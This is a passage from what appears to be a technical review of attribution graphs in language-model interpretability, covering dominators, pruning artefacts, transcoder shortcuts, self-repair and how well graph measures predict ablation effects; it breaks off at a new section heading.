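People can reasonably disagree about how much this matters. On one view, most of an unpruned graph is noise, because almost every feature has some tiny effect on almost every later one. A strict test for dominators then fails for uninteresting reasons, and pruning reveals the real route. On the other view, the weak edges are evidence about whether every path passes through $c$, and deleting the paths that avoid $c$ before checking that claim assumes it is true.

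Some evidence supports the first view. In *DifFRACT*, attributions should add up to a fixed total. Its default pruning cut edges about tenfold but raised the average error in that total by only about four percentage points. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues found that the best way to get a graph of a given size is to train a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as needed and then prune. Training a sparser transcoder and leaving its graph unpruned worked less well.

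Pruning can remove every path around a node even when the total loss is small. It is therefore a reasonable way to find the main route, but it can't show that this route is the only one.

### Ways around a feature

The main reason to expect other routes is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. What a feature adds in layer 3 stays available to every later layer and to the output, so it can affect the answer without passing through any feature in between.

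Cross-layer transcoders extend this reach. Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length from token to output of 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. A path of two or three edges passes through only one or two features, and many short paths are less likely than long ones to share a feature.

Some of these shortcuts may not exist in the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs, and one neuron in the second layer combines the results. The network can't give the answer without the second-layer neuron, so that neuron is a true chokepoint. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features, and its first-layer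 features wrote the final answer directly.

The training penalty encourages this. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, for instance, its combined output vector is only twice as long as if it wrote to one. A longer write-up of the same work reports signs of the problem in real models. When Google's Gemma-2-2B was analyzed with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across the layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the model's true circuits, but it does mean that a bypass in the graph doesn't prove there is one in the model.

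Error nodes cause a different problem, because they bring in influence partway through the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compute a replacement score, the share of the output's influence that traces back to tokens instead of error nodes. In one comparison it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones. The rest came from computation that the transcoders had failed to reproduce, and some of the tokens' influence may pass through that computation and bypass every named feature. In a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

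Frozen attention can hide influence completely, as it may have done with the word "National" in the acronym prompt. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The original kind of attribution graph shows a strong direct edge from "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. They found that features for the name of an aunt or uncle helped direct its attention there. When they removed only the effect of those features on attention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names.

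The model may also have backup routes that are missing from the pruned graph. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for logic gates in circuits and finds that OR gates, where either input is enough, typically link backup paths for the same function. A backup that contributes little on a given prompt has a low weight, so pruning is likely to remove it, even though it may take over if we ablate the main route.

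The same work finds that AND gates often connect paths that serve different functions and are all necessary, so a node can be necessary even when some paths avoid it. Transcoder features often have an activation threshold, so they can behave like AND gates. Suppose $c$ in the example switches on only if its input is at least 0.9. It receives 0.8 from $a$ and 0.2 from $b$. Removing $b$ now switches $c$ off and lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.10, although $b$ is not a dominator.

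### Feedforward loops

In the smallest bypass, node A feeds B, B feeds C, and A also feeds C directly. Biologists call this pattern a feedforward loop, although it contains no cycle. In the example, $a$, $c$ and $t$ form this pattern.

An exploratory post counted these loops in 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. The forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against work that relies heavily on language models, so the results need some caution. For each graph, the author generated 1,000 random graphs that kept the number of edges into and out of each node and the forward direction of the edges. Feedforward loops were more common than chance in all 99 graphs, on average by 25.7 standard deviations (the mean Z-score). These scores rise steeply with the number of edges, so the average doesn't show how strong the pattern is in a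 typical graph.

The middle node B of such a loop can't dominate the output if the source reaches A and C reaches the output. We can follow any path from the source to A, take the direct edge to C, and continue to the output. This path never visits B, because the graph has no cycles and so B can't come before A or after C.

The graphs in the study had 24 to 433 nodes, which suggests they had already been pruned. Many shortcuts evidently survive pruning. But the post didn't count dominators. It also didn't compare each shortcut's weight with that of the longer route, so a loop whose direct edge carries 1 per cent of the influence counts as much as one whose direct edge carries half.

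### Whole layers and groups of features

The model always has unavoidable nodes if we make the nodes large enough. All influence from the prompt to the output passes through the residual stream between any two consecutive layers. If we treat the residual stream at that point, across all token positions, as a single node, that node is a dominator.

The number of routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, which makes it hard to tell which heads carried the influence. Kamath and colleagues therefore represent the residual stream at every layer with features and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Every path then crosses every layer, so all the nodes of one layer, including its error nodes, form a vertex cut.

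Such a cut exists for every prompt and every answer, so finding it doesn't help explain how the model solved a particular problem. Blocking it would erase everything the model had computed from the prompt up to that point. A cut is informative only if it is a small part of a layer.

Grouping features raises a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. We can create a dominator in any graph that has a vertex cut by merging the nodes in the cut. In the example, merging $a$ and $b$ creates one, although $a$ mostly promotes the answer and the effects of $b$ nearly cancel. On a real prompt, we could merge all the features that respond to the word "Dallas" and, ignoring any direct edge to the output, call the merged node unavoidable.

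There are still good reasons to group features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. If the model has a bottleneck for saying "during", it probably consists of several features. The researchers group features by hand because no automated method they tried covered all the cases they needed. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. A researcher who plans to look for dominators should choose the groups before running the calculation. Merging random groups of the same size from the same layers would also help, by showing how often such groups become dominators.

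### Bottlenecks that pruning creates

Pruning can hide a bypass, and it can also leave a circuit that works in a way the original model didn't. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives a clear example from small transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a short phrase containing a name. In the pruned circuit, all the computation ran through two nodes, one for each gender.

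The original model used an attention head that attended from the last word to the name. Pruning removed the nodes that determined where the head attended, so in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its two remaining nodes responded strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. According to the post, the original model could not have used this mechanism. The two-node cut therefore existed in the pruned circuit but did not accurately describe the model.

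The same pruning method also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for similar performance on the ordinary task. A commenter suggests that this is possible because, in a very large graph, one can produce almost any result by choosing which important nodes to remove so that their effects cancel in the right way.

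This method searches for the nodes that give the right answer when everything else is off. Researchers usually prune attribution graphs by influence instead, without optimising the pruned graph's answer. The post's author therefore expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, but adds that someone should check this.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a stricter test on a language model with 67 million parameters. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the small graph contains six pieces of the model's weights and the large graph contains 150. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers kept the pieces in each graph and removed the others in different ways.

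| Pieces in the graph | All others removed | Others partly removed at random | Others removed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The adversary is an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. If the six-piece graph contained everything relevant, removing any combination of the other pieces should not matter. With all the other pieces removed, the six produce "her" even more reliably than the full model does. But the six don't suppress the routes that lead to other words, so the model stops producing "her" when the adversary leaves some of those routes in.

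A second prompt required the model to close an angle bracket. In the original model, removing the pieces that carry the output of the first graph's layer 1 attention lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same pieces from the graph with everything outside it turned off, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so this simpler test made a necessary part of the model look avoidable. Under adversarial masking, the probability fell to 0.021.

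The adversarial test can also be too strict. An adversary can combine random interference from otherwise unused pieces into an effect that would almost never occur in practice. The researchers suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make. So the result below 0.0005 shows that the six-piece graph is far from complete, but it doesn't show that the missing routes often change the answer.

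A very narrow circuit may have to be trained into a model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) removes edges gradually and retrains the model as it goes. For circuits of 16 edges or fewer, this preserved an accuracy of 0.965. Cutting to the same size in one step and then retraining preserved only 0.026. Retraining without pruning didn't concentrate influence in a small circuit. This suggests that a model can work through very few connections, but that ordinary training doesn't usually produce such a circuit.

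### Keeping what survives many settings

If the result depends on the pruning threshold, one response is to try several. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same attribution graph at different thresholds and keeps only the edges that appear every time. Its main score is the share of the graph's total influence on the output that remains with only the chosen edges.

In one run with three settings, the pruned graphs had 25,478, 6,917 and 625 edges and retained 0.93, 0.88 and 0.78 of the influence. The consensus graph had about a fortieth as many edges as the largest graph, with a fairly modest loss of influence. But it had the same number of edges and the same score as the smallest single graph, so using three settings added little in this case.

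Only 180 edges survived under all 25 settings, and they retained 0.72 of the influence. One of those settings produced the 625-edge graph, so 445 of that graph's edges must have been missing from at least one other graph. Changing the thresholds can evidently change which edges survive as well as how many.

Parekh also tested the consensus graph in the model by activation patching, which copies activations from a normal run into a damaged one. Parekh damaged the run by setting a random half of the model's internal vectors, each at one layer and token position, to zero. Restoring the positions in the consensus graph raised the correct answer's logit by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random positions and 1.6 for matched positions outside the graph. The increase was larger than for random positions on 18 of 20 prompts ($p = 0.0004$) and larger than for matched positions on 17 of 20 ($p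 = 0.0026$).

The result was weaker when Parekh swapped in activations from another prompt. The consensus positions then won on only 12 and 13 of the 20 prompts, and neither count was statistically significant. In a separate test, zeroing the consensus positions lowered the logit by 22.2, only slightly more than the 20.1 from zeroing random positions. These tests also change the whole vector at a position, so they can't show that a particular feature is necessary.

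The consensus graph has a more basic problem for finding dominators, because it keeps only the edges that survive every setting and so contains no more bypasses than any individual graph. A node that is a dominator in even one of those graphs is also a dominator in the consensus, as long as a path from source to target remains. We should instead look at the union, which contains every edge that survived at least once. A dominator of the union is a dominator in every individual graph that still connects the source to the target.

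The difference between the two can be large. In Parekh's three-setting run, 6,214 edges appeared in only some of the graphs and had enough influence to count as possible alternative routes. When Parekh added up influence edge by edge, these edges carried 45 per cent of it, compared with 47 per cent for the consensus.

### Measuring how much goes around

Strictly unavoidable features are probably rare in unpruned graphs because there are so many paths around each feature. That doesn't make every bottleneck an artefact of pruning, since we can relax the definition so that a very weak bypass doesn't disqualify a node.

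Let $W$ be the total absolute weight of all the paths from $s$ to $t$, and let $W_{-v}$ be the total after we remove node $v$. We can call $v$ a near-dominator if

$$1 - \frac{W_{-v}}{W} \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

This means that at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the absolute path weight passes through $v$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0 and every edge has a nonzero weight, this is the ordinary definition of a dominator. In the example, $c$ qualifies when $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.20, and $a$ qualifies when it is at least 0.28. The definition also works for a set of nodes if we remove them all at once, which helps with near-duplicate features.

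We still have to choose $\varepsilon$, but adding a bypass that carries 1 per cent of the weight now lowers a node's share by at most about one percentage point.

We can also use the relaxed definition to relate a dominator in a pruned graph to the full graph. Suppose pruning deletes a share $\delta$ of the absolute path weight, and $v$ is a dominator of what remains. Every path that avoids $v$ was deleted, so those paths carry at most $\delta$ of the weight in the full graph, and at least $1-\delta$ passes through $v$. If pruning deleted 2 per cent of the weight, $v$ is nearly unavoidable in the full graph, but if it deleted 40 per cent, we know only that $v$ carries at least 60 per cent.

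This suggests a test. We start with the unpruned graph, raise the threshold in steps, and record how much path weight remains each time a node becomes a dominator. In the example, we can again rank the edges by the absolute weight of the paths that use them:

| Edges removed | Path weight kept | Dominators | Share through c | Share through a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | none | 80% | 72% |
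| a→t | 92% | none | 87% | 70% |
| also b→d and d→t | 80% | c | 100% | 80% |
| also b→c | 64% | a and c | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give each node's share of the weight that remains. Pruning raises the share of $c$ from 80 to 100 per cent without changing the model. Node $c$ becomes a dominator only after we delete 20 per cent of the path weight, so in the model it is the main route but not the only one. A more convincing bottleneck would become a dominator after we deleted only 1 or 2 per cent.

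On a real attribution graph, we should scale the weights of the edges into each node once, before pruning. If we rescale them after each pruning step, the remaining weights into each node always add up to 1, and the calculation leaves out the weight we removed. We also need to measure path weight directly, because a node threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean the graph has kept 80 per cent of the weight between a particular token and the output.

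The calculation is worth doing both with and without the error nodes as sources. If a feature carries 95 per cent of the weight from the tokens but only 60 per cent when we include the error nodes, much of the output depends on influence that we can't trace and that bypasses the feature.

No published study appears to have run this sweep on real attribution graphs. It would reveal weak bypasses that pruning had removed, but not bypasses that act by changing attention, because those have no edges even in the unpruned graph. It also would not correct for false shortcuts introduced by a cross-layer transcoder. Repeating the sweep with per-layer transcoders would help expose them. If a group of features for the same concept carried 95 per cent of the weight in the per-layer graph and 50 per cent in the cross-layer one, we would need to intervene in the model to find out which graph was more accurate.

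## Which measure predicts what an intervention does

Interventions can settle disagreements between graphs, but they take time, so researchers want to know in advance which nodes are worth ablating. Because an attribution graph is linear, we can calculate exactly what ablating a node would do in the graph. We can then compare each of the four measures with that calculation, and the calculation with experiments on real models.

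### Removing a node from a linear graph

Setting a node $v$ to zero deletes every path that contains $v$ and leaves the other paths unchanged. The output $y$ therefore falls by the signed sum of the path weights through $v$:

$$y - y_{-v} = B_{v,s}\,B_{t,v}$$

The first factor is the activation of $v$, because $s$ has a value of 1. The second is how much the output changes per unit of $v$. For $b$, the activation is 0.5 and the paths from $b$ to $t$ add up to 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so ablating $b$ removes 0.05.

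In a real graph, a feature also receives input from other tokens and from error nodes, and ablation removes that too. The general formula is therefore $a_v B_{t,v}$, where $a_v$ is the feature's whole activation. If an error node added 0.5 to $c$ in the example, ablating $c$ would remove 1.50, of which only 1.00 came from $s$. A measure computed for a single token can't predict the full effect of an ablation unless that token supplies all of the feature's input.

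The effect also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Many researchers use a feature's average over other prompts instead of zero. If the average for $c$ were 0.6, this would remove only 0.40. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the usual kinds of ablation are different doses of the same treatment, and that the data, not the researcher, determine the dose. Two experiments that ablate the same feature can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

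### Four measures against the benchmark

The table lists the four nodes by the size of their effect. A node's influence share is the fraction of absolute path weight that passes through it. In this example, that share matches the score used for pruning. Betweenness uses logarithmic edge lengths and counts all pairs of nodes.

| Node | Contribution removed | Output afterwards | Influence share | Path frequency, k = 2 | Dominates t | In the minimum cut | Betweenness |
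|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1.00 | −0.05 | 80% | 100% | no | no | 3 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.05 | 72% | 50% | no | yes | 2 |
| d | −0.15 | 1.10 | 12% | 0% | no | no | 0 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.90 | 28% | 50% | no | yes | 1 |

The mismatch is largest for $b$. It belongs to the only minimum cut and has more than twice the influence share of $d$, yet ablating it barely changes the output because its two paths, with weights of 0.20 and −0.15, nearly cancel. Neither measure accounts for this cancellation, since the cut has to include $b$ as long as both paths exist, whatever their signs, and the influence share adds the absolute values of their weights.

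The cancellation also makes the effect of $b$ depend on what else we ablate. If we remove $d$ first, removing $b$ lowers the output by 0.20, four times as much as before.

Path frequency gives $a$ and $b$ the same score because each lies on one of the two strongest paths, although intervening on $a$ removes 18 times as much as intervening on $b$. It gives $d$ zero because the path through $d$ is only the third strongest. Betweenness ranks $c$ and $a$ in the right order but also gives $d$ zero, because no strongest path between two other nodes runs through it.

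None of the nodes dominates $t$, so dominator analysis doesn't distinguish between them. Still, removing $a$ reduces the output from 0.95 to 0.05, and removing $c$ makes it slightly negative. Ablating a dominator always removes everything the source contributes, but ablating a node that isn't a dominator can remove nearly all of it.

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The correlation with the size of the effect is 0.80 for both the influence share and betweenness, 0.63 for path frequency, and −0.45 for betweenness measured in hops. Four nodes are far too few to infer much about real graphs, but this example shows that the definition of length can matter more than the choice between measures.

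A minimum cut is meant for removing several nodes together, so we test it by removing pairs. Removing the cut, $a$ and $b$, takes the output to exactly zero, as it should. But removing $a$ and $c$ takes it to −0.15, so the cut isn't the pair that lowers the output most. The individual effects of $a$ and $c$ add up to 1.90, but removing both lowers the output by only 1.10, because the sum counts the path s–a–c–t twice. Single-node effects add up correctly only if no path contains two of the chosen nodes.

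In the linear graph, one backward pass gives $B_{t,v}$ for every node, and multiplying by the activations gives the exact effect of ablating any single node, so we don't need any of the four measures to predict it. A graph measure could do better only by capturing something about the model that this calculation misses.

### Thresholds, missing features and attention

In the earlier variant of the example, where $c$ has an activation threshold, removing $b$ switches $c$ off and lowers the output by 0.85 instead of 0.05. The linear calculation uses the slope at the recorded activations, so it doesn't account for a feature switching off.

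The four measures also can't predict when an intervention will activate an inactive feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are suppressed by known-entity features when a question is about a person or thing familiar to the model. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it has no node for a suppressed feature and no edge showing what suppresses it. Ablating the known-entity features could therefore activate a "can't answer" feature that is missing from the graph.

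Changes in attention are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Using the graph, they could trace the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but not to anything that explained why the model preferred that option. They then found three features that seemed to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. If such features act by directing attention, their path weights in the graph will be much too small.

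How often this matters probably varies with the behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors added to a model's activations to control whether it refuses a request. Freezing all the attention scores reduced steering performance by only about 8.75 per cent across two model families. A graph with frozen attention may therefore miss fairly little for refusal, although it missed the main step for the multiple-choice question.

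### Self-repair

Much of the research on self-repair uses the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the difference between the logits of the two names, and they know which attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three main heads changes this gap, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The joint effect exceeds the sum because each group compensates when the other is ablated, whereas in the linear example with $a$ and $c$ it was smaller than the sum because the two nodes shared a path.

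Gong and colleagues prove that examining an intact model's components one at a time cannot reveal some backups. They construct two components with the same activation, the same effect on the output when ablated, and the same derivative. One is irrelevant, while the other takes over when the main components fail. Any score based on those three quantities must rate the two equally. The proof doesn't cover measures that use the whole graph. But a backup feature that is inactive on the prompt has no node in an attribution graph, so graph measures would miss it too.

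One way to find backup heads is to measure each candidate's ablation effect with the main heads in place and again without them, then rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best tested score that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths lowered the figure to about 40 per cent, so the method was detecting backups for the main heads and not a general reaction to damage. It needs only two extra runs per candidate, plus two that all the candidates share.

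Ahmad and colleagues instead propose that a component that seems to compensate for an ablated one was already opposing it, and that ablation only removes the signal it was opposing. They call such a component a counterweight. In the example graph, node $d$ is a counterweight because it suppresses the answer in proportion to $b$. When we ablate $b$, we lose 0.20 of support through $c$ but also 0.15 of suppression through $d$. Someone who looked only at the path through $c$ would conclude that the network had repaired three quarters of the damage, even though nothing in it had changed its behaviour.

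To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues used true and false versions of the same statements and asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved the signal in those neurons gradually from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution of neurons and other directions further on. The contribution of a direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

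$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Of the 81 directions the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere.

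They also tested the name task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of dormant backups, because a head can look dormant even if its response is perfectly linear. For example, a head with an own contribution of 0.3 and a slope of −0.3 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.3 once the signal is at its midpoint.

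If counterweights explain most self-repair, a signed path calculation should capture much of it, provided the graph includes the suppressing edges. Measures based on absolute weights would still get it wrong, for the same reason they overrate $b$.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much damage models repair at different sizes. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and split the loss into parts. Let $D$ be the direct contribution the ablated heads had made to the gap between the names. The harm $H$ that actually reaches the output is

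$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is the suppression that other heads release, $B$ is the net extra contribution from the remaining components (not the matrix $B$ above), and $N$ comes from the final normalisation step. They compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, at the point where each had lost a direct contribution of 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
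| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harm at the output | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Share of the loss left after released suppression | about 27% | nearly 90% |
| Suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |

The smallest model repaired slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest repaired only about a quarter of it. Larger models suppress the right name less to begin with, so ablation has less suppression to remove. Self-repair also occurred after milder damage. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten of the heads in Pythia 410M at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

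This suggests that simple predictions may work better in larger models, at least for this task. But the largest model in the comparison has 12 billion parameters, and the experiment concerns attention heads, not transcoder features. An attribution graph would also omit part of the released suppression, because it treats attention as fixed, while where the suppressing heads attend depends partly on the signal that ablation removes.

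### Influence scores against measured ablations

Ameisen and colleagues ran the most direct check on attribution graphs. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which includes indirect paths, predicted the size of the change better than the weight of its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone.

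They also compared each feature's influence on later features with the effect that ablating it had on them. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, and few pairs combined a large value on one measure with little or no value on the other. This is good evidence that the graph describes something real, although at that correlation one ranking accounts for only about half of the variance in the other.

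The experiment was also an easier test for the graph to pass than an ordinary ablation. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed, so the test couldn't reveal effects that work by changing attention. They also replaced the MLP outputs over a short range of layers with values computed in advance, which prevents the rest of the model from reacting within that range. They point out that this makes the direct effect of one feature on another almost certain to match the graph, so the real test is whether the later effects match too.

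Those predictions become less accurate with distance. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and its linear stand-in in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Their directions diverged further with each layer, and their sizes diverged even more. Predictions are therefore more reliable for a feature close to the output than for an early one, even if both have the same influence score.

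A predicted effect may also need a stronger intervention than ablation. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the feature for saying a word with A in second place had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to minus five times its original value had a larger one. This feature was the only one in its group, while the group for the letter D had six. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, and they often have to push features well past zero to change what the model writes.

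Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that similar-looking features can have very different effects. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two of its active features responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature feeds into features for colour codes in computer programs. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

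In the formula $a_v B_{t,v}$, both features had a substantial activation ($a_v$), but on the grass prompt only one had a strong path to the answer ($B_{t,v}$). The descriptions researchers usually rely on, such as the texts that activate a feature most, mainly concern $a_v$.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

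| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections to later features improved the predictions more than the words a feature promotes did, but even with all the available information, the predictions were only moderately better than chance. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. The ranking also used average connections over many texts instead of a graph for each prompt, so calculating $B_{t,v}$ on those graphs might predict better.

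Graphs have also helped researchers choose interventions in image generators. *DifFRACT* reports experiments on correcting a model's tendency to give an object its usual colour even when the prompt asks for a different one. With the same budget, changing features chosen from the attribution graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen only because they were active at the same time.

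### Choosing a group of components

The benchmark calculation can also be used to choose components. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to the individual MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, on the task of choosing the right form of a verb, such as "is" or "are". They froze the nonlinear steps and computed how much the output changes per unit change in each neuron's activation. They then multiplied this by the difference between the neuron's activations on two versions of a sentence, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

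Keeping about 200 neurons and setting the others to their averages almost fully preserved the model's preference for the right verb, and setting only those 200 to their averages almost fully removed it. Both tests ran on the original model with nothing frozen, which makes them stricter than a comparison inside the linear graph. The linear calculation also did better in almost every setting than a common alternative that averages the model's true gradients over ten steps.

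But even knowing every single-node effect exactly may not identify the best group of nodes. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that fully describing $n$ components could require testing all $2^n$ combinations, because the components' individual effects may not add up to their joint effect. Their method instead learns a ranking of the components. It repeatedly picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the top $k$ components, replaces the rest with their values from a different prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the model's behaviour changes less.

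On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the version that ranks connections scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. In the researchers' own comparisons, the method also beat a ranking based on the measured effect of replacing one component at a time. So even a measure that correctly predicted the effect of ablating each component alone would have been a worse guide than this method to which components to keep together. This favours testing a vertex cut as a set over judging it by the individual effects of its members.

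### Best routes and token replacements

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) reports the largest recent test of path-based scores against interventions. The goal was to predict which words in a prompt an answer depends on. The test uses the same graph as attention flow, which has no transcoder features, and it scores input tokens, not the nodes in between.

RIFT treats the graph as an electrical network. An edge of weight $w$ has a resistance of $1/w$, and the resistance of a path is the sum over its edges. A token's score is one divided by the resistance of its easiest path to the answer:

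$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\min_P \sum_{e \in P} 1/w_e}$$

A single weak edge gives a path high resistance, because a weight of 0.01 adds 100. A simpler alternative, the widest path, scores a path by its weakest edge alone. We can compute both with one pass backwards through the layers, and RIFT takes at most a few milliseconds per prompt.

Jin and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They fixed the analysis in advance and used 576 new prompts. Most were artificial, such as a list of records like "river: M" followed by a request for one of the values. The remaining 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time, trying two random replacements for each, and measured the average change in the model's support for the answer.

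| Score | Average Spearman correlation with measured effects, by dataset |
|---|---|
| RIFT (easiest path) | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Widest path | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Token distance, attention rollout or attention flow | at most 0.37 |

Random replacements are noisy, and the effects of two replacements for the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of a single replacement 77 to 96 per cent as well as another replacement did. It beat all three standard alternatives in each of the nine datasets, by 0.23 to 0.88.

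Attention flow mostly measured how early a token was. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the tokens exactly from first to last. The measured effects had almost no relation to position, so this ranking was of little use for predicting them.

The reason is that early tokens have many more routes to the answer. A route can stay at its current position or move forward at each layer, but it can't move back. For a token $m$ positions before the answer in a model with $L$ layers, the number of routes is

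$$N = \binom{m+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer has only 28 routes, while one 100 positions earlier has about $3 \times 10^{27}$.

Jin and colleagues prove that if every edge has the same weight $w$ and there are $L \geq 2$ layers, attention flow increases linearly with a token's distance $m$ from the answer, attention rollout increases much faster, and RIFT gives every token the same score. The source has $m+1$ edges to positions that can still reach the answer, so the maximum flow is at most $w(m+1)$. Sending $w$ along each of $m+1$ routes that share no edges reaches this limit. Each route moves to a different position in the first layer, stays there, and moves to the answer in the last layer. Attention rollout adds up the products of the weights along all $N$ routes, which gives $w^L N$. RIFT's scores are equal because every route has the same resistance,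 $L/w$.

Real attention weights are far from equal, so the proof shows where the bias comes from but not how large it is in practice. It also doesn't show why the easiest path predicts effects so well. Jin and colleagues suggest that the content of the answer travels along a few strong routes, while many weak ones together produce an effect of position.

RIFT and the benchmark use different kinds of edges, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the benchmark, the sum over all paths is exact and any single path is an approximation. An attention weight measures how strongly one position attends to another, but not what information is moved or whether it helps the answer. Attention weights are also never negative, so weak paths that might cancel in a signed calculation can only add up. Edges in an attribution graph have signs and measure linear effects on their targets. We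 therefore can't conclude from RIFT that the strongest path would beat a signed path sum in an attribution graph.

It does give a reason to distrust sums of absolute weights over very many paths, and to test single-path scores instead. Jin and colleagues tried choosing the path with the largest product of weights, which is also the shortest path in betweenness with logarithmic lengths. This did worse than RIFT in seven of the nine datasets, by 0.04 to 0.10, and about equally well in the other two.

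RIFT would need some care on an attribution graph, because paths there vary in length and each extra edge adds resistance, whereas every path in the attention graph has exactly $L$ edges. In the example, using absolute weights, the easiest path through $a$ or $c$ scores 0.31, and the easiest paths through $b$ and $d$ score about 0.18 each. These scores separate the two important nodes from the others, but they don't show that $b$ matters less than $d$.

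The best routes also had few nodes in between. In 94 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the dataset, the route made a single jump from the token that held the answer to the final position. Such a route stays at the token's position until the jump and at the final position afterwards, so the layer where it jumps is more interesting than the positions it passes through. In the Qwen3 models, most jumps on the artificial tasks were at the same layer, but Jin and colleagues haven't tested that layer by intervention.

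### Betweenness among features

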